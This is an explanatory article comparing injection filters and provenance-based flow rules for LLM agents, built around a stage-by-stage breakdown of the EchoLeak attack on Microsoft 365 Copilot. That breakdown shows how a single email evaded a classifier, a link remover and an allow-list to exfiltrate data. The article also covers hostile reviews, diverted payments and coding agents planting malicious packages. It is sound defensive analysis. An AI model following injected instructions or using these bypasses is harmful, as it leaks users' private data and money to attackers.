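EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the two defences differ. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, without opening the email or clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*,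 the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack had four stages:

| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email arrives | A classifier for injections | The text read like instructions to an employee |
| Copilot retrieves it along with internal data | None that kept them apart | The model could apply the email's instructions to the internal data |
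| The answer includes a web address containing private data | Software that removes outside links | It didn't recognise every format for a link |
| The user's browser loads an image from that address | A list of approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other sites |

Injected instructions were hard for the classifier to detect because employees receive instructions by email all day. Ravia, whose company sells a product to detect such messages, thinks the task is inherently difficult but not impossible.

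The permitted-flow rule would have stopped the disclosure regardless of the email's wording, because the address contained internal data and the attacker's server was not permitted to read that data.

However, the rule would have worked only if the system had applied it when the browser loaded the image. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a check on its tools would have found nothing to block. The check also had to follow the request to its final destination. If it had treated the approved Microsoft service as the recipient, it would have failed just as the list of approved sites did.

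The rule would make Copilot less convenient to use. Once Copilot had read internal files, its answer couldn't load an image from an outside address that the model had written. Links would need the same restriction, since clicking one also sends the address. An employee who asked how the company's budget compared with a supplier's public prices might get the comparison without a working link to the prices, or have to approve the link first. Microsoft could reduce this inconvenience by allowing addresses that Copilot copies unchanged from trusted sources, much as Meta does for its travel assistant. Microsoft could estimate how many answers the rule would affect by applying it to past answers and counting the blocked addresses.

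A stricter rule would exclude outside email from answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends this as a default. The rule would also prevent an outsider's email from distorting those answers, which permitted flow can't do. But it would inconvenience users more, because a question such as "What have we agreed with this supplier?" needs both the supplier's emails and the company's own notes.

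Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against each part of the attack, but they ran no experiments. They rate the stricter rule as failing to stop the final theft, yet they also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses such emails. The ratings are therefore a poor basis for choosing a defence.

### A text-only summariser

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. They propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs and apply them to ten example systems. They start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They assess the designs by argument and don't measure them.

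One example system summarises product reviews for shoppers. It has no tools, so the worst an injected review can do is promote one product or discredit another. Flow rules can restrict little here, because the user asked for a summary of the reviews and every review is untrusted.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model read each review separately and mark it against fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", before the system combines the results. With 200 reviews, one hostile review can change the share in any category by at most half a percentage point, which its author could also achieve with an ordinary fake review. The summary is less flexible because it leaves out anything that doesn't fit a category.

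If the shop wants free-form summaries, a filter is the better choice. A false alarm usually does little harm, because it removes only one review out of many. But the shop should check which reviews the filter removes. Angry customers often write orders such as "do not buy this", and a filter that removes these as injections would make products look better. The summariser must also display only plain text, because displaying links or images from the model's output would give it the same kind of sink as Copilot.

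### An email or payments assistant

Provenance rules best suit an assistant that does predictable tasks with serious consequences. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. The assistant can therefore commit to a plan before it reads any messages without becoming much less useful.

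Users' requests may be less predictable when they involve payments, since a user can ask the assistant to make whatever payment a document requests. A company should look through its own users' requests before assuming they are predictable.

Even with a fixed plan, the account number for a payment may come from an untrusted invoice. A sensible rule would accept only an account already in the supplier records and send any change to a person. This would stop a payment from being diverted by a hidden instruction, a forged invoice or a reading error. An inflated amount would still need a separate check against the order.

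Asking the user to approve every action is a weaker substitute. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing a draft is fairly easy at a desk but much harder by voice, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in an email with invisible characters. A filter can still help against distorted summaries, but it shouldn't be the only protection for the account number.

### An open-ended coding or browsing agent

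Neither defence has a clear advantage for an agent whose next step depends on what it has just read. A coding agent, for example, needs to read documentation and packages written by strangers. The safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for such an agent lets it see outside code only as a strictly formatted description, with limits such as a maximum of 30 characters for function names. An injection would be unlikely to get through in that form, but the agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

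Approval works badly here as well. A hijacked agent can write code that refers to a malicious package and wait for the programmer to install it, rather than downloading it itself, so no forbidden flow occurs while the agent is running. The code should therefore keep an untrusted label until somebody reviews it, but ordinary code repositories have nowhere to store such a label.

Removing capabilities probably protects these agents the most. A coding agent can work in a sandbox without passwords or customer data, and a browsing agent can use a browser that isn't logged in to anything. The company can then enforce flow rules at a few dangerous sinks, such as publishing code or using a password, and filter the rest if its own test shows the agent remains useful with the filter on. If the job requires untrusted text, private data and outside actions in the same session, the agent needs supervision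 under the Rule of Two.

Some browsing jobs are predictable enough for stricter rules, such as posting a comment that the user dictated.

### How the defence changes later counts

A filter logs text that looks suspicious. A flow check logs data that was about to go somewhere it shouldn't, whatever the wording or cause. The same month of activity therefore produces two very different records:

| Event | Filter's log | Flow check's log |
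|---|---|---|
| A newsletter tells readers to ignore last week's email | Possible false alarm | Nothing |
| The model ignores a crude injection | One entry | Nothing |
| A disguised injection makes the agent try to send out a file | Nothing | One entry |
| The agent picks the wrong recipient by mistake | Nothing | One entry |
| An injection distorts a summary | Perhaps one entry | Nothing |

Suppose a company's filter flags 400 emails in June. In July the company replaces it with a flow check, which blocks 25 actions. This 94% drop doesn't show that attacks fell, because the filter counted emails and the flow check counted attempted actions. The number of attacks could have doubled.

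Flow checks also produce log entries when there is no attack. The 18.8 approvals that FIDES needed in Kolluri and colleagues' test all came from harmless tasks. Some attacks, however, are never logged. If an agent follows a fixed plan, as in CaMeL, an injected instruction to use another tool never leads to a tool call that the check could refuse.

Running both defences for a month doesn't establish a fixed ratio between the texts the filter flags and the flows provenance tracking blocks. A ratio of 16 to 1 in that month would change as soon as attackers disguised their texts better or employees used the assistant for different work. Changing the filter's threshold can also change the number of blocked flows, because the filter stops some texts before the agent reads them.

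The company should publish the logs as separate series and mark the date the defence changed. If it wants to continue the old series, it can keep the filter running without letting it block anything. Each entry in the flow log should list the sources that influenced the action, so that a reviewer can use them to decide whether the cause was an injection, a mistake or an overly strict rule. Without the sources, the log has the same problem as incident records that describe a leak but not its cause.

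### Whether to pay for both

The value of a second defence depends on what the first one misses. These invented results come from a test with 100 attack goals and 200 legitimate tasks:

| | No defence | Filter | Provenance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts of data or money | 30 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Distorted answers | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 160 | 150 | 130 | 122 |

Used alone, the filter prevents 12 successful attacks and stops 10 tasks from being completed. Added to provenance rules, it prevents only 3 more attacks and stops 8 more tasks from being completed. A company that tested the filter alone would overestimate fourfold how many attacks it prevents when added to provenance rules.

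Filtering and provenance tracking are worth combining because they fail for different reasons. A filter can catch some text that would distort an answer without breaking a flow rule. It may also catch an injection in a document that has lost its provenance label or was wrongly marked as trusted. If it removes crude attacks early, users see fewer approval requests caused by attackers. EchoLeak supports combining different kinds of defence, but not simply adding more layers, because the attack avoided the classifier, the link remover and the list of approved sites, which each checked for a known form of wording, link or address.

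The drawback of using both defences is that the company has to maintain flow rules as well as a filter, and users lose tasks to the errors of each. In the invented test, the second defence would not be worth losing the 8 tasks if a distorted answer merely recommended the wrong toaster, but it could be if the answers guided medical decisions. It would also be worth more to a company whose flow rules cover only a few sinks, because the filter would then have to stop more of the thefts.
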